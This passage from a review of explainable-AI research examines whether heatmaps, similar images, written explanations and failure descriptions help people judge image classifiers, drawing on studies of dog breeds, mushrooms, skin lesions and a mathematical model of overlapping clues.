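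According to Nguyen and colleagues, the dog heatmaps often marked a broad part of the body without pinpointing a feature that distinguishes the breed. Someone who doesn't know what separates a Gordon setter from a Bernese mountain dog learns nothing from a coloured patch over the chest, except that the model seems to have located the dog. Colin and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty with the two kinds of fox.

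Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps that fitted the object better were more useful. They measured how well each map matched a box that people had drawn around the object, and compared that with how accurately people judged the image. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.22, which suggests that a closer match adds little to joint accuracy. The check covered only images that the model had labelled correctly, so it can't show whether a misplaced map helps people catch an error.

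### Similar photographs and mushrooms

The similar photographs gave the best result on ImageNet in the mixed set. On natural dog photographs, the people who saw them were the only group to beat the model, with 82.88%. In one example, the model labels a bee eater "lorikeet". The three photographs of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacks, so a person can reject the label without knowing either bird. A heatmap on the bee eater doesn't allow this comparison. The method fails when the wrong class looks almost the same as the right one, as it often did with the adversarial dogs.

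Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, found the same advantage in decisions about mushrooms, where a mistake could be fatal. Their 501 participants had a model's help, and different groups saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, similar examples, or concepts that parts of the network respond to. Similar examples generally improved decisions the most.

The effects of explanations varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations were particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. These cases correspond to the "revealing" and "convincing" cases in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray study. A mushroom picker can't choose to get only those explanations, so the average effect matters more than the best case.

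Neither study included a planted shortcut. Similar examples could reveal a shortcut if they all share a background, but participants in Müller and Klausing's railway experiment did not object to that pattern.

### Skin diagnosis by the public and by doctors

Mushroom pickers and dermatologists differ in how well they can check a model's answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used skin images to test people at both ends of this range of ability. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

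In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each classified 12 images as melanoma or harmless mole, once with the model's help and once without it. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on 10 of the 12. Participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% without help to 75.8% with it, still below the model's 83.3%.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of advice. The table shows how much each kind changed accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows the model accuracy at which gains and losses would cancel, assuming they stay the same size when the model is wrong more often.

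| Advice | Model right | Model wrong | Overall | Break-even model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| With Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

The explanations, written by the multimodal language model GPT-4V, helped people most when the model was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Adding a heatmap to the prediction changed little. The break-even point is almost the same in all four rows, so the explanations seem to have made people follow the model more without making them better at telling when it was right. People gained overall because the model was accurate. If a shortcut made the model wrong on half the images from some group of patients, all four kinds of advice would lower people's accuracy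 on that group's images.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each image, which was much harder than choosing between two diseases. Without help, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and at least one of their diagnoses was right in 16.1%. With the model, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues describe experienced doctors as resilient to the model's mistakes, but the figures also suggest that doctors relied on the model too little. The researchers selected the images so that the model would be right on about 79% of them, yet the doctors' first diagnosis was right on only about 33% with its help. Accuracy rose more when all three of a doctor's diagnoses were counted, which suggests that many doctors listed the model's answer but didn't put it first. On a real ward that could be sensible,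 because a doctor can order a test to decide between two possibilities.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article about the study, reports that the doctors did best with the prediction alone. The two experiments used different tasks, so they can't show that expertise alone explains the difference between doctors and the public. In both experiments, people who saw the model's answer before forming their own did worse when the model was wrong.

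Zewe also reports, without giving figures, that people did much better than the models on images with atypical symptoms or unrelated features. Shortcuts are most likely to mislead a model on images with unrelated features, so people may still be able to catch such errors.

### Heatmaps and dataset bias

Heatmaps have been more helpful when people were asked about the model itself. In Müller's review, the most consistent benefits came from tasks in which people had to find a bias or another fault. The evidence includes the husky experiment and Colin and colleagues' prediction test. In interviews, professional developers also reported using saliency maps to form and test ideas about which features a model used and why it might fail on new data.

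The interviews also showed that some developers stopped looking once a few heatmaps had revealed an apparent problem. They risked missing other faults, or assuming that a fault in a handful of images affected the whole dataset.

The benefit also depends on the type of fault. Heatmaps helped people judge a faulty model when it relied on a spurious correlation, but not when it had been trained on wrong labels, its weights had been scrambled, or the test images were unlike the training images. Müller's explanation is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model used, so it helps when the model uses the wrong part. If a model relies on snow, the heatmap marks the snow, but if a model was trained on wrong labels, the heatmap may still mark the animal.

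One study in the review contradicts this. Shen and Huang (2020) showed people heatmaps for misclassified images and asked them to identify the wrong label the model had given. The heatmaps made people less accurate when the error came from a correlation with the background. The results may differ because the tasks did. In Colin and colleagues' test, people studied a series of images and could learn one rule, such as "snow means wolf". A heatmap of a single image shows that the model used the water behind an object, but not which of the many labels associated with water it chose.

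A heatmap that marks the background also seems to have little effect on what people do. Several studies in the review compared ordinary heatmaps with ones that marked regions people consider irrelevant, often because the researchers had trained the model on a spurious correlation, and found little difference in performance. Well-placed heatmaps could even do harm, because people then agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

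### Estimating how accurate a model is

People might also use heatmaps to judge a whole model before relying on it. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith et al., 2025) tested this with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with saliency maps. They then estimated what percentage of the class a ResNet-50 would label correctly and predicted whether it would be right on six more photographs.

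| Saliency map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions about single images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Participants estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either other method, and made significantly better predictions with it than with LIME. The advantage was small, and no group worked without maps, so the experiment can't show that any of the maps helped. The ResNet-34 in Nguyen and colleagues' study labels 73.31% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and ResNet-50 is a larger version of the same design. If the 12 classes were typical, someone who always predicted "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

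Trust in the classifier did not reflect how useful the heatmaps were. Average trust differed by less than 0.1 between the groups on a five-point scale. Mathematical quality scores were no better a guide to usefulness, since Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven scores.

### When different mistakes help

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that even models that are more accurate than people overall make mistakes that differ from people's in consistent ways, as complementarity requires. A simple algorithm that combined human and model answers did better than people alone, a model alone, or a pair of models. The two sets of answers therefore contain complementary information, but the algorithm made the final decision, and the heatmap experiments suggest that people often fail to use that information.

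Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to explain one reason for this failure in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In the model, a person and an AI system each have a number of clues about the right answer. The overlap λ is the share of the system's clues that the person already has. If she doesn't realise that they share clues, she counts the shared ones twice.

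In their model, each side has a capability τ that grows with its number of clues. Its accuracy alone is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A person who ignores the overlap and gives the system's evidence a weight β, her trust, has an accuracy of

Φ((τₕ + βτₐ) ÷ √(2(τₕ + β²τₐ + 2βλτₐ)))

Here τₕ is the person's capability, τₐ is the system's, and the λ term penalizes double counting. In this invented example, each clue adds 0.1 to capability, the person has 20 clues, and β is 1.

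| System's clues | Shared with the person | Person alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 83.4% |
| 36 | 18 | 84.1% | 91.0% | 90.4% |

A weak system helps the person a lot when all its clues are new to her. When she already has nine of its ten clues, it makes her slightly less accurate than she is alone, because it mostly repeats what she knows and she takes this as confirmation. Halving her trust to 0.5 would bring her accuracy back to 84.0%. In the last row, the system is so strong that she would do better to always accept its answer. The dog photographs resemble this case, since most participants knew little that the model had missed.

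Kong and colleagues tested their model on text instead of images. They used data from 315 people who answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from GPT-4o or the much smaller language model Llama-3.1-8b and could revise their own. The participants' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, significantly more than the 85.1% that people reached with its help, while people with Llama did about as well as Llama alone (79.5% against 78.7%). People gave the systems only about a quarter of the optimal weight. They did not completely ignore the overlap, which was small anyway, so the experiment is better evidence of too little trust than of double counting.

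Kong and colleagues recommend training AI systems to supply what people lack. Chanda and colleagues did nearly the opposite by training a classifier on dermatologists' own criteria. Explanations based on these familiar criteria raised trust slightly, but in Kong and colleagues' model, a system adds less when it uses the same clues as a person.

Shortcuts complicate this advice. A classifier that relies on the water behind a bird uses a clue that a birdwatcher ignores, so the overlap is low. This is useful on ordinary images, where the water carries information about the species. When the background conflicts with the bird, however, the water suggests the wrong species. Kong and colleagues' model doesn't cover this case, because every clue in it stays equally reliable. Low overlap still lets the birdwatcher correct the error, provided she doesn't defer to the classifier.

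### Telling people where the model fails

Developers could describe the kinds of image on which a model fails instead of showing a heatmap for every image. For the invented classifier at the start of this section, the description might be "Often wrong when the background is unusual for the object." To use this advice, a person only has to recognise an unusual background, not interpret a coloured patch. If she follows it perfectly, she achieves ideal switching, which raises joint accuracy from 89.5% to 94% when 10% of the images are conflicting.

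*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such descriptions with 225 participants, who judged online reviews, satellite images or birds. It found that descriptions can raise joint accuracy by helping people notice more of the model's failures and rely on it more where it is accurate. Heatmaps mostly lacked the second effect, because they made people agree with the model even when it was wrong. But the experiment did not compare descriptions with heatmaps, so the claim that descriptions work better rests on comparing separate studies with different tasks.

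The description probably has to be specific. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt every answer, which raises both *f* and *h* in the worked example. Among people who saw only predictions in Adebayo and colleagues' study, such a warning lowered ratings of the normal model but not of the faulty one.

Unlike a heatmap, a description also requires someone to have already found the shortcut and measured the model's accuracy on enough conflicting images to describe the failure. At that point, developers may prefer to retrain the model, so a description is most useful when they can't, as with the colour network for sugar beet leaves. If they have found only one of two shortcuts, the description could make things worse, because people may assume the model is safe on images the description doesn't mention.
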